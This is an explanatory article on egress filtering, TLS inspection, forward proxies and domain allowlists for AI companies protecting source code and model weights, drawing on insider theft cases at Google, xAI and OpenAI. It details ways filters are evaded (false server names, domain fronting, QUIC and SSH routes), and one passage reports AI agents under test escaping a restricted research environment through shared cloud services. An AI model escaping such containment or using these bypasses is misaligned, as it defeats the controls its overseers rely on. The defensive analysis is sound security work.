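# TLS Inspection and Network Egress Filtering Against Insider Data Theft

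## How data leaves a company network and what a filter can see

Egress is the network traffic that leaves an organisation's systems, and egress filtering is the practice of deciding which of it to allow. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts web and most other internet traffic and proves the server's identity. In TLS inspection, the organisation decrypts outbound traffic at a point it controls, examines it, and encrypts it again before sending it on.

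Companies that build AI use TLS inspection and egress filtering to keep source code and model weights inside their networks. Source code is the human-readable text of a company's programs. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run the model.

These controls apply to insiders, people with legitimate access to a company's systems, such as employees and contractors. Official definitions differ on whether the word implies wrongdoing. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts anyone who has or had authorised access, including vendors and repair people. The entry for *insider* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a narrower definition, limited to people who use their authorised access in a way the organisation did not approve. The broad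 sense fits network controls better because a filter handles everyone's traffic, cannot measure intent, and may also stop an honest mistake, such as sending a sensitive document to the wrong company.

A filter's abilities depend on what it can read, which changes during a single connection. Suppose an engineer at an AI company uses a browser on a work laptop to upload a 50-megabyte archive of source code to a personal account at a file-sharing site called files.example. The company has no controls yet, only a device that records all traffic between its network and the internet.

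### The lookup

Computers on the internet reach each other by numerical IP addresses, so the laptop first has to look up the address for files.example through the Domain Name System (DNS). It sends the name to a recursive resolver, a server usually run by the company or its internet provider that looks up addresses for many machines. The resolver finds the address and sends it back.

In traditional DNS, queries and responses travel unencrypted. Anyone watching the traffic can read the full domain name, the address of the machine that sent the query and the time it was sent. Wicinski wrote in *DNS Privacy Considerations* (2021) that almost all of this traffic was still unencrypted, although browsers and mobile devices had begun to use encrypted forms.

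The DNS query includes the domain but not the page or account the engineer wants, and it does not show whether the engineer is visiting to upload a file or read one. Lookup records also have gaps, because browsers cache recent answers and a second visit may produce no query.

### The connection

The laptop now opens a connection to the address it received, at port 443. A port is a number that directs traffic to one service on the receiving machine, and 443 is the usual one for encrypted web traffic. Each packet of data carries the sender's and receiver's addresses unencrypted, because routers need them to deliver it. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) explains that encryption protocols cannot hide these addresses, the length of each packet, or the time it was sent.

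An IP address is weaker evidence of a connection's destination than a domain name. Many servers host several domains at one address, as Rescorla, Oku and colleagues note in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*. If files.example rents space from a large hosting provider, its address may identify only the provider, and a firewall rule that blocks that address may also block unrelated sites.

### The TLS handshake

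Before the browser sends anything about the file, it and the server agree on encryption keys in an exchange called the handshake. The current standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, defines this exchange.

1. The browser sends a message called ClientHello. It lists the TLS versions and ciphers the browser supports, contains the browser's public share of a key exchange, and gives the name of the site wanted in a field called the server name, or SNI.
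2. The server replies with a ServerHello, which contains its choices and its own public share. Each side combines the share it received with a private number it has kept back, and both arrive at the same secret. An eavesdropper who has copied both messages cannot work it out.
3. From this point both sides encrypt. The server sends its certificate, then a signature over the handshake, then a check code that would expose any tampering.
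4. The browser verifies all of these, sends a check code of its own, and can begin the upload.

The client sends the server name in its first message, before any shared keys exist, because a machine that hosts many sites needs the name to choose which certificate to present. The name is the best evidence an observer can get from the exchange, since it identifies the site even when the IP address does not. Rescorla and colleagues call it "perhaps the most sensitive information left unencrypted in TLS 1.3". Their extension, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), encrypts it and became a standard in March 2026.

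The certificate used to be a second source for the same fact. Under TLS 1.2, the previous version, the server sends it unencrypted, so a passive observer can read which domain it covers and who issued it. Under TLS 1.3 the observer usually cannot, according to *Observability for Post-Quantum TLS Readiness* (2026). TLS 1.3 is now the more common version. *Network Impact of Post-Quantum Certificate Chain sizes on Time to First Byte* (2026) analysed national traffic data and found TLS 1.3 adoption of about 85% among content delivery networks, which serve websites from many locations on their owners' behalf, and about 76% among other servers.

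Recording the traffic and decrypting it later doesn't solve this problem. TLS 1.2 allowed a form of key exchange that let anyone with the server's private key decrypt recorded sessions, but TLS 1.3 removed it. *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Souppaya, Wells et al., 2025) describes the trouble this caused for companies that had relied on passive decryption to monitor their own TLS 1.2 traffic. The change makes little difference to the engineer's upload, because the company never had the file-sharing site's private key. To read the upload in transit, the company has to become one of the two ends of the encrypted connection, which certificates are designed to prevent.

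### Certificates, authorities and trust stores

A certificate is a small file that ties a domain name to a public key, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Anyone can copy a certificate, so the server also has to sign the handshake, which only the holder of the matching private key can do.

A browser trusts a site's certificate if it has been signed by an organisation called a certificate authority that the browser already trusts. The authority normally checks that the applicant controls the domain before signing. The browser or operating system comes with a list of trusted authorities, called a trust store, which holds the certificates of root authorities. Root authorities sign certificates for intermediate authorities, which sign the certificates of individual sites.

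*A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (de Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot, 2020) describes how the browser then checks the site's certificate. The browser verifies the signatures one by one, from the site's certificate up to a root in the trust store. It also confirms that the certificate covers the requested domain and that every certificate in the chain is in date and unrevoked. If the chain doesn't end in a trusted root, the user may get a warning or an error page.

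The browser generally accepts any root in the store, even if the site uses a different authority. There are hundreds of root authorities, and *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes each as a single point of failure, because one that signs a false certificate can help an impostor pass for the real site. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs, makes such certificates easier to discover but does not stop authorities from issuing them. Chrome enforces it only for certificates that lead back to a root in its built-in store.

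A company that manages its employees' laptops can install its own root certificate on them. Microsoft documents that the Edge browser trusts roots that users or companies install, as well as the built-in ones. Chrome does the same for connections over TCP, the web's older transport protocol. For connections over QUIC, a newer transport protocol, Chromium lets local settings remove trust but not add it, so a company root has no effect.

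Once the company's root certificate is in a laptop's trust store, the laptop will accept certificates the company issues for files.example or almost any other site. TLS inspection depends on this because the inspection system answers the browser in the site's place. On a phone or laptop without the company root, the same substitution would normally trigger a certificate warning. Even when inspection works smoothly, the browser can verify only its connection to the inspection product and must rely on that product to check the real site, as CISA's March 2017 alert *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* pointed out.

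### The upload itself

After the handshake, the browser sends the file inside an HTTP request, the standard message format of the web. HTTPS is HTTP carried over TLS. The request consists of a path (which page or folder), headers (which usually include the token that identifies the engineer's account) and a body (the archive). TLS encrypts all of it. According to the CIO Council's *Introduction to HTTPS*, a US government guide, HTTPS protects information including the path, the query string and the body of an upload, but the lookup and the connection can still reveal information such as the domain and the originating address.

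The monitoring device can record how much data leaves the network without decrypting anything. Rescorla states that TLS does not hide the length of the data it carries, though either end may pad its messages to obscure it. Padding can only make a transfer look larger, so the engineer's 50-megabyte archive will appear as at least 50 megabytes going out.

Zeek, an open-source passive network monitor, produces such records. The documentation page for its *ssl.log* explains sample web visits from 2020, including one with an early form of encrypted server name.

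| What the monitor recorded | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 | TLS 1.3, server name encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's address and port | visible | visible | visible |
| Duration | 0.50 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 6.02 seconds |
| Bytes from client to server | 929 | 831 | 2,193 |
| Bytes from server to client | 31,113 | 34,650 | 45,269 |
| Server name | visible | visible | hidden |
| Certificate's subject and issuer | visible | hidden | hidden |

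The last column gives figures for the larger of two connections that the browser opened to each site. In all three cases someone was fetching a web page, so most of the bytes came in. The engineer's upload would instead send some 50 million bytes out and bring very few back. In the third visit the browser had also encrypted its DNS lookup, and Zeek had no record of the site's name from any source.

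The lengths and timings of encrypted traffic can reveal which website someone visited. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* cites work that identified websites from these patterns alone with 91% to 95% accuracy. Every visit in those tests went to one of a known set of sites, and identifying sites in open traffic is harder. The method may show that the engineer used a file-sharing site, which the server name often reveals already, but it does not show what was in the archive. Size could be a clue if the company knows the exact length of a weights file and someone sends an unaltered copy, but compressing or splitting the file removes the match.

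Without decryption, the company knows that a certain laptop looked up files.example at a certain time, connected to it and sent about 50 megabytes. It does not know whether the archive held source code or personal photos, or whose account received it. If the company also stores documents at files.example, uploads to the engineer's personal account and to the company's account go to the same domain, under the same server name, and may look identical from outside.

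### Where the four controls act

Companies have four main network controls to set against an upload like this one, and each takes hold at a different point.

- DNS filtering acts on the lookup: the resolver refuses to translate certain domain names, and the laptop gets no address to connect to.
- Restricting destinations acts on the connection: a firewall or a forward proxy, which is a server that makes outside connections on behalf of company machines, refuses any destination the company has not permitted.
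- TLS inspection acts on the handshake, where the company's system presents its own certificate, and this makes the request and the file readable.
- A volume cap, or egress cap, acts on the transfer: it sets a hard limit on how much data a set of machines may send out in a given time.

Only TLS inspection involves decryption. De Carné de Carnavalet and van Oorschot make the same distinction for government-ordered content filtering, where blocking by address, protocol or DNS works on encrypted traffic, but matching keywords or blocking particular URLs requires readable text. Data loss prevention tools, which search outgoing traffic for sensitive material, also need readable text.

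Controls that work without decryption therefore intrude less on privacy and break less software, but they are also less precise. DNS filtering and destination rules would stop the engineer if the company had no use for files.example, but would let the upload through if it did. An upload cap applies regardless of destination or content, so 50 megabytes of source code might pass under a limit that would stop a weights file thousands of times larger.

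### Outside the network

All four controls cover only data that crosses the network. If an engineer copies the archive to a removable drive, prints it, or photographs the screen with a personal phone, nothing passes through the company's network exits, so no filter there will record it. Data can also leave this way through carelessness. CISA lists losing a portable storage device that holds sensitive information as an example of insider negligence.

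These routes need their own controls, such as disabling USB storage on laptops, logging print jobs, and keeping phones out of certain rooms. Each route also suits different material. A few photographs can capture an important page of code or a design document, but a large model's weights run to billions of numbers, so a drive is a far more practical way to carry them out than paper or a camera.

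## Setting the goal: what recorded thefts show must be stopped

A planner has to decide what the four controls are for before choosing among them. Prevention means that the data never leaves. Slowing a theft gives the company more time to notice it. Detection means that someone at the company learns of a transfer in time to act. If all of these fail, good records may still let the company prove who took what. Prevention usually disrupts work the most, because a rule that blocks a thief also blocks colleagues who need the same site.

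Court cases involving Google, xAI and OpenAI give detailed public accounts of how material leaves AI companies. They are a skewed sample, because unnoticed thefts never reach a court. A jury convicted the Google engineer, but the details of the other two cases are allegations from the companies' own filings.

### Google: a year of small uploads

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres, so he had permission to read confidential documents about them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and continued from time to time until 2 May 2023. He copied the documents' contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, rather than the originals, from Google's network. The government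 counted 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, as Courthouse News reported in *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, and said that 105 of the documents held trade secrets.

Google had a data loss prevention system that logged certain transfers. In the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024, prosecutors alleged that copying data into Notes and exporting the notes as PDFs evaded this system. A likely explanation is that such systems often recognise a file by its name, its confidentiality label or a fingerprint computed from its exact bytes. A PDF exported from a note may share none of these with the original file, even if it contains every word.

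Google first noticed Ding because of a different upload. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he sent more files to a second personal account, and by 8 December a Google investigator was questioning him. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the company information he held, and did not mention the earlier files. The Department of Justice alleged that Google found those only on 29 December, after learning that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. Google suspended his access, searched his network activity history and found uploads going back to May 2022.

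The first upload was by then 587 days old. Google had the records all along, but no alert or search had picked them out.

DNS filtering and destination rules would have done little here, because Google's staff need Google's cloud and a personal account there is on a permitted domain. A volume cap would not have helped much either, because the average daily volume was probably small. If each page took 100 kilobytes, a rough guess for text with some diagrams, the total was about 1.4 gigabytes, or 4 megabytes a day. TLS inspection could have revealed the receiving account and the text of the files, but someone would still have had to write a rule that treated either as suspicious.

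In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The trial evidence included the uploads to his personal account (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. He let the theft convictions stand (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI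 trade-secret theft*).

In December 2023 Ding downloaded the files from his personal cloud account to his own computer, and prosecutors treated this as a further theft. Courthouse News reported that Chhabria doubted this at a hearing before the ruling, because Ding had already taken the same material when he uploaded it. On that view, the theft is complete once the data reaches the personal account, and the log of the upload becomes central evidence. In any case, an employer normally could not see a download from a personal account to a personal computer.

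### xAI: seventeen days from copying to discovery

Xuechen Li joined xAI, which makes the Grok models, in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. His work gave him access to components across the company's technology. The events alleged in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) took weeks, whereas Ding's took more than a year.

xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 Li renamed and compressed confidential files on his work laptop, uploaded them to storage he controlled, and deleted his browser history and system logs. That day he also received the last of about $7 million from selling company shares. He resigned on 28 July, having already accepted a job at OpenAI that was to start on 19 August. On 1 August, his last day, he signed a certificate stating that he had returned all company documents.

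xAI discovered the copying on 11 August, 17 days after it happened and 10 days after Li had left. Staff found it during a routine review of logs from security software designed to detect and prevent data theft. By the company's account, Li then admitted taking the files and hiding his tracks, both in a handwritten statement and in meetings with his lawyer present. The admission, too, is xAI's allegation.

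xAI describes the destination as "physical or online storage systems", so some of the material may have gone onto a drive, which no network control would have detected. It also refers to an account to which Li uploaded files. A rule permitting only named destinations would have blocked that upload if the company had no business use for the service, and DNS filtering might have done the same. TLS inspection would have made the files readable to inspection software. Renaming them makes little difference to software that reads contents, and it can usually unpack an ordinary compressed archive, but not a password-protected one. Whether a volume cap would have helped depends on how much Li took.

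xAI could still reconstruct the transfer because its security software had logs that Li had not deleted, or could not. An investigation that depended on the laptop's own records might have found much less.

### OpenAI: files allegedly sent on the last day

Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, accusing former Apple employees of taking confidential information to OpenAI's hardware division. OpenAI denies this. In October it alleged that an employee who left for Apple had sent more than 100 files about an unreleased product to a personal account, according to Reuters' *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about unreleased device* (2026).

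Bot Mutiny's summary of both sides' filings, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Employee Sent Over 100 Confidential Files* (2026), gives more detail. The employee, whom the public copy of the filing does not name, came from Apple, worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple. OpenAI alleges that the files included detailed images of the device, manufacturing data and supplier information. It says that some of them left OpenAI just after midnight, Singapore time, on 2 June 2026, the employee's last day. OpenAI learned of this through a forensic investigation arising from Apple's lawsuit, and raised the matter with Apple on 9 October, 129 days after the employee's last day.

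Apple disputes the accusation. It told the court that it began investigating the day OpenAI raised the matter and had found no confidential OpenAI information by 12 October. It asked for specifics so it could search again, and says OpenAI went to court instead of replying. Reuters reported that Apple also says it has procedures to stop new employees from using former employers' secrets, and that it has found no evidence for OpenAI's claims. The court had made no findings on the matter when Bot Mutiny described the filings in mid-October.

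If the allegation is true, the right control depends on the kind of personal account. Company email leaves through a mail server, which can normally scan attachments without TLS inspection. For an upload through a browser, the company would need a destination rule to block it or decryption to read it. The Singapore timestamp may mean the employee was travelling, in which case a filter at an office exit could have inspected the transfer only if the laptop sent its traffic back through the company's network.

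The discovery at Google began with a conference appearance, and the one at OpenAI began with another company's lawsuit. Neither began with a network alert. Only xAI describes a routine check that worked, though only after the employee had left.

### What there is to protect, and how large it is

The right goal also depends on what someone might take. An AI company's most sensitive files differ in size by a factor of a million or more. In the table below, a source repository holds a project's code and usually its change history.

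| Asset | Typical size | Is a fragment useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Design document | Kilobytes to megabytes | Yes: one page can give away an idea |
| Source repository | Megabytes to gigabytes | Often: a few files may contain the key method |
| Weights of a frontier model | Hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes | Rarely: a model normally needs all its weights to run |

A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Storing each weight in half a byte, with some loss of accuracy, reduces that to 500 gigabytes. Even the smaller figure is more than 350 times the rough estimate for everything Ding uploaded.

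The volume of outbound data is therefore a good signal of weight theft but a poor one of document theft. An insider can send a design document in an ordinary email or just remember its main point. A thief has to take nearly all of the weights, and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to send that much data to the internet from the machines that store them. Source code lies in between, because a whole repository may stand out but a single important file will not.

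Recorded thefts provide little evidence about how model weights are stolen, though the stakes may be highest there. Ding's trade secrets concerned chips, data-centre hardware and the software that manages them, while OpenAI's filing concerns a device. xAI describes its loss only broadly, as "cutting-edge AI technologies". A plan to protect weights must therefore be based mainly on their size and where they are stored.

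A planner also needs to know which documents are really secret. Ding's lawyers told the jury that Google had wrongly labelled some documents confidential, including an image of a cartoon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). A filter that relies on such labels would raise false alarms, and the staff who review alarms would soon learn to ignore them.

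### Three kinds of insider

A departing employee in a hurry takes material within days of resigning. A patient insider takes a little at a time over months while still doing the job. An administrator runs the controls and can change their rules. A company's realistic goal depends on which of these insiders it faces and on whether they are taking small files or model weights.

| Insider | Documents and source code | Model weights |
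|---|---|---|
| Hurried leaver | Prevent uploads to unapproved sites; detect the rest within a day or so | Prevent |
| Patient insider | Slow; detect from totals over months; prove afterwards | Prevent bulk copying; slow and detect the rest |
| Administrator | Detect and prove, if someone else holds the logs | Prevent only if rule changes need a second person |

The hurried leaver has little time to experiment, so an ordinary block may stop the attempt or push the person towards a route that leaves better evidence. Some companies tighten access when an employee gives notice. That might have caught the files that OpenAI says went out on the employee's last day, but it would have come too late for Li, who allegedly copied xAI's files on Friday 25 July and resigned the following Monday. The controls therefore have to cover everyone all the time, including people who have given no sign of leaving.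 If xAI had reviewed its logs every working day, it could have confronted Li on the Monday he resigned, when he still had four days left at the company.

Ding is the example of the patient insider, though not a very skilled one. The judge called his theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went unnoticed for 19 months. A more careful person who stayed away from investor conferences might have gone undetected for longer. Preventing this kind of loss is not a realistic goal for documents, because each transfer can look like normal work. Detecting it requires adding up what one person sends to one account over months. At Ding's estimated average of 4 megabytes a day, two terabytes of weights would take more than 1,300 years to send. An insider stealing weights therefore has to send far more each day,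 which makes the theft easier to notice.

A planner must also account for the filter's administrator, though no court has described that person in these cases. An administrator can permit a new destination, exempt a program from inspection, raise a volume cap or switch off logging. Li allegedly deleted logs on his own laptop, and an administrator may be able to delete everyone's. Adding another filter does not help if the same person runs it. The company has to require a second person to approve each rule change and send the logs to a system that a different team controls.

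Even requiring a second person's approval works only if that person takes the job seriously. While Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned his access badge on three days so that he would appear to be at the office. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this, according to the Department of Justice. An administrator who needs an approval may likewise get it as a favour from someone who doesn't ask what it is for.

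### What proof can achieve

Proving a theft afterwards is often the most attainable goal, and planners can overlook its legal value. US trade secret law, as xAI's complaint cites it, protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Network controls help meet that requirement even if a thief gets past them. In Ding's indictment, prosecutors listed Google's data loss prevention system and its logging of file transfers among such measures, along with guards, badges and restricted access to documents.

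The remedy may still be slow and small. Ding's sentence came 32 months after Google found his uploads. MLex reported that his lawyers had argued that Google suffered no actual loss and pointed to the judge's finding that he never used the documents to build a product. A thief who used the material would presumably face a heavier penalty, but only after the company had been harmed.

Getting the data back is harder still. According to the government, Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything while more than 1,000 Google files were still in his other account. xAI alleges that Li changed the password of the account holding its files on the day it demanded their return, and later said through his lawyer that he could not remember the new one. Once a copy is in a personal account, the former employer needs the suspect's cooperation or a court to recover it. That may be tolerable for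 a design document that will be out of date in a year, but it is a strong reason to put prevention first for weights, which a thief can go on copying.

### Turning goals into requirements

A goal such as "stop data theft" gives an engineer nothing to build and a tester nothing to check. Requirements drawn from these cases can be much more specific:

- Nobody can send more than an agreed amount of data out of the machines that store weights, whatever the destination.
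- A person looks at every unusual upload by the next working day.
- Investigators can search any employee's uploads over at least the past two years. Google needed records 19 months old.
- Nobody can change a filter rule or delete its logs alone.
- The same rules apply to a company laptop in a hotel as to one in the office.

A tester can check each of these with harmless data. For the second, for example, the tester uploads a dummy archive to a personal account and counts the hours until someone calls about it.

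## Forcing traffic through one exit and allowing only named domains

A company can enforce requirements like these only if its outbound traffic passes through a point where the company can refuse and record connections. On most networks, a machine can by default connect to any address on the internet. The company has to block those direct connections, route outbound traffic through a single exit, and decide which destinations that exit allows.

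### Closing every route but one

The starting rule is default deny, which means the firewall blocks every connection unless someone has explicitly permitted it. CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception* reproduces this rule from NIST's catalogue of security controls. The rule covers both inbound and outbound traffic and is meant to allow only essential, approved connections. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* lists the same requirement for organisations that handle sensitive government information.

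Default deny does little against insider data theft unless the exceptions name destinations as well as protocols. Truyo's *SC.L2-3.13.6*, a page on security assessments for US defence contractors, gives the example of an administrator who sets a firewall to deny all traffic, reviews each service in the new environment, and decides to permit only outbound HTTP and HTTPS. The administrator then tests the services and comments the rules. The method is sound, but the resulting rule would not stop the engineer who uploads source code to files.example, because the upload uses HTTPS.

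Firewalls traditionally work with addresses, whereas a forward proxy can work with names. The usual design combines them:

1. The firewall drops all outbound traffic from company machines.
2. It makes one exception, for connections that come from the forward proxy.
3. Company machines can connect to the proxy but to nothing outside.
4. The proxy checks each request against a domain allowlist and logs the result, whether it permits the request or refuses it.

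If a company sets up the proxy but leaves the old routes open, traffic can still bypass the filter. InfoQ (2025) quotes a warning about this from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, which offers a forward proxy as a preview service. The proxy works alongside a NAT gateway, which lets machines with private addresses reach the internet. Traffic that goes straight to the gateway skips the proxy's rules.

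### What happens in a CONNECT request

An explicit proxy requires someone to configure the browser or machine with the proxy's address and port, as *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances* (Waked, Mannan and Youssef, 2018) explains. When the engineer opens files.example, the browser sends the proxy a request to make the connection.

1. The browser connects to the proxy and sends a short message, CONNECT files.example:443. The IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, describes this request as one that specifies a host and port. It comes before any encryption with the site, so the proxy can read the name.
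2. The proxy compares the name with its allowlist. In AWS's *How does Network Firewall Proxy work?*, this happens before any DNS lookup, so an insider can't smuggle data out inside the name of a forbidden domain.
3. If the rules permit the name, the proxy looks up the address itself and opens a TCP connection to it.
4. The proxy reports success to the browser. Under the HTTP standard, which Pardue quotes in a mailing-list discussion, any success response switches the proxy to tunnel mode, in which it passes data back and forth.
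5. The browser carries out the TLS handshake with files.example through the tunnel and starts the upload. AWS's proxy can still refuse the connection at this stage because of the destination's address.

If files.example is not on the list, the attempt ends at step 2 and is logged with the machine, the domain name and the time. If it is on the list, the proxy forwards the archive but cannot read it. AWS notes that a rule that blocks uploads by matching the HTTP method POST has no effect on HTTPS requests unless the customer turns on TLS inspection.

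According to http.dev, a reference site on web protocols, production proxies restrict CONNECT requests to port 443 or to approved destinations, because an unrestricted proxy can relay spam or scan internal networks. A tunnel to port 443 can still carry traffic other than web traffic. An insider could run a remote-login server on that port at home, although the allowlist would normally refuse the server's name.

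A transparent proxy needs no such configuration. The browser addresses its packets to the site, and the network redirects them to the proxy. Waked and colleagues note that such proxies can work without the user's knowledge.

| | Explicit proxy | Transparent proxy |
|---|---|---|
| How traffic gets there | The program sends it | The network redirects it |
| Name available to the filter | Host in the CONNECT request | Server name in the TLS handshake |
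| Who looks up the address | The proxy | The client |
| Programs that ignore proxy settings | Fail | Usually work |
| Identifying the user | The proxy can require a login | Usually by the machine's address |

The third row matters most for security. With an explicit proxy, a malicious program can request a domain name but cannot choose the address it resolves to. With a transparent proxy, the program can choose both, so the filter needs an extra check. Transparent proxies are easier for researchers, whose command-line tools often ignore proxy settings. A company can use the explicit proxy by default and the transparent one for a short list of tools that need it.

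### Traffic that goes around the proxy

A laptop in a hotel uses the hotel's internet connection, which the office firewall doesn't control. The company can require an always-on virtual private network (VPN), which carries all of the laptop's traffic back to the company, or install a program that sends the traffic to a cloud proxy. Either must fail closed, meaning that if it stops running, the laptop loses all internet access except what it needs to reconnect and open the hotel's login page. Some companies save bandwidth by sending only internal traffic through the VPN, but this leaves web uploads unfiltered. An engineer with administrator rights on the laptop may be able to switch off the protection, so the company should withhold those rights or raise an alert when a laptop stops reporting.

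An ordinary CONNECT request carries only TCP, but QUIC, the transport under HTTP/3, runs over UDP. If the firewall lets UDP out on port 443, a browser can reach a site without using the proxy. An extension called CONNECT-UDP lets a proxy carry QUIC, according to http.dev, but not every product supports it. AWS's preview proxy handles only HTTP/1.1 and may drop anything newer.

Blocking outbound UDP is the simplest solution, since browsers normally fall back to TCP. It also avoids the problem that Chrome does not accept a company root certificate over QUIC. Video calls suffer most because they work best over UDP, so the company may need an exception for its meeting provider's addresses.

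**SSH and Git.** Secure Shell (SSH) is an encrypted protocol for logging in to remote machines. Developers also use it to send their work to a code host with Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to source code. An SSH connection contains no server name, so a domain rule has nothing to match. AWS's *How to control non-HTTP and non-HTTPS traffic to a DNS domain* describes a workaround that uses a small program to look up the domain's addresses and write them into the firewall rule. The rule is as imprecise as any other address rule, and it is wrong whenever the addresses change between updates.

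An SSH connection can carry other traffic inside it, so an exception for SSH can let that traffic out too. It is usually safer to block outbound SSH and have developers use Git over HTTPS, which goes through the proxy. Git over HTTPS uses different URLs for downloading and uploading code, so a proxy that decrypts the traffic could allow downloads and block uploads.

In a cloud account, anyone with enough permissions can create a network with its own internet gateway in a few minutes, and its traffic will bypass the office network. To prevent this, the company can route all its cloud networks through one shared exit and let only a small network team create gateways. AWS also has a preview mode that inspects traffic at internet gateways across a whole organisation without changes to each network's routes. AWS's forward proxy, however, requires settings on each machine that direct its traffic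 to the proxy, according to AWS's *Pre-requisites*.

Even a cloud network with no gateway may have other ways out. For example, a machine may be able to copy files to storage in someone else's account over the cloud provider's own network. In July 2026, AI agents under test got out of a restricted research environment. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the incident that denying direct internet access was not enough, because its machines could reach shared services, cloud systems and private links that had their own outside connections. It has since added controls to stop machines from changing their own network boundaries.

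### What a match proves

An allowlist entry is a domain name, such as packages.example. The filter has to check whether each connection is really going to that domain, and the evidence it uses may be weak.

With an explicit proxy, the filter matches the host in the CONNECT request. The proxy then looks up the name itself, so a match shows that the connection went to an address belonging to packages.example. It doesn't show which site the client asked for after the tunnel opened, and many sites can share one address.

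An inline filter usually matches the server name in the TLS handshake, which the client supplies. AWS says its main firewall product checks domain lists against this name, not the address, and does not do its own DNS lookup. An insider could write a program that connects to a rented server but puts a permitted name, such as packages.example, in the server name field. The filter would allow the connection, and the rented server would accept it because the insider can configure that server to ignore the name.

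Matching by address avoids that trick but brings back the problem of shared hosting. Google's *Cloud NGFW Enterprise Domain/SNI Filtering Codelab [Optional TLS Inspection]* describes one product that turns domain names into a list of addresses and enforces the list, and a more advanced one that reads the server name.

To catch a false server name, the filter has to compare it with something the client can't invent, such as the destination address. In 2025, AWS advised customers to write separate address rules to deal with manipulated names. Its firewall can now also match the domain whose lookup returned the destination address, and AWS's *RulesSourceList* describes lists that require both this domain and the server name to match. The rented server would fail this check because no lookup of packages.example returns its address. However, large sites give different addresses to different users,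 so the filter must know which ones the client received, or it will block legitimate traffic.

The filter can instead check the server's certificate. With TLS inspection turned on, AWS drops a connection if the server name is missing or does not match the certificate. The filter also has to check that a trusted authority signed the certificate, because anyone can make one for packages.example without that signature. Under TLS 1.3, a filter can't read the certificate unless it decrypts the connection. It could open a second connection to the same address to request the certificate, but the insider's server could relay that request to the real packages.example and return the genuine certificate.

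| What the filter matches | What a match shows | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Host in the CONNECT request | The proxy looked up that name and connected to the result | Another site at the same address |
| Server name alone | The client wrote that name | Any server that ignores the name |
| Address alone | The packets went to that address | Any site hosted there |
| Server name and address | The name belongs at that address | Another site at the same address |
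| Server name and valid certificate | The server can prove its right to the name | Another site or account behind the same server |

The last two rows still allow domain fronting. A large hosting network may serve both packages.example and the insider's own site. The client gives packages.example as the server name, receives a genuine certificate, and then asks for the other site inside the encrypted request. Some hosting networks refuse mismatched requests. A company that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names itself.

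The client sends the server name only after it has opened a TCP connection, so a filter in the path may let that connection reach a forbidden server before the filter has a name to check. AWS has an option that holds the connection back until the filter has read the name. Without this option, very little data can escape, but the outside server's operator can see that someone tried to connect.

A careless entry on the list can undo all of these checks. In AWS's format, an entry that begins with a dot, such as .example.com, matches the domain and every subdomain. This is convenient for a company's own domain, but if a storage provider gives each customer a subdomain, one such entry permits every customer's storage, including the engineer's. The entry for that provider should give the company's own subdomain in full.

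### A developer with three zones

Suppose an AI developer divides its network into three zones: staff laptops, a research cluster, and the machines that hold the weights of its best models. Each zone has its own default-deny rule and list of allowed domains.

| | Laptops | Research cluster | Machines holding weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way out | Proxy, through an always-on VPN | Separate proxy | None |
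| Permitted destinations | Approved categories of site and named work services | A few exact host names | Named internal services only |
| Software packages | Internal mirror | Internal mirror | Signed copies, after review |
| Public models and datasets | Internal mirror | Internal mirror | Signed copies, after review |
| Who approves an exception | Manager and security team | Research lead and security team | Two people from different teams |
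| How long it lasts | 90 days | One project, 30 days at most | One transfer |

The numbers of days are illustrative. What matters is that every exception ends unless someone renews it.

#### Laptops

Staff read documentation, papers and news on thousands of sites, so nobody can list them all. The developer can permit or block whole categories instead. AWS (2026) added category filtering to its firewall in January, with predefined categories that include generative AI services, social media and streaming. The developer in this example blocks file-sharing sites, personal email and AI services it hasn't approved. A category rule relies on the vendor's judgement of each site and permits many sites that nobody at the company has looked at.

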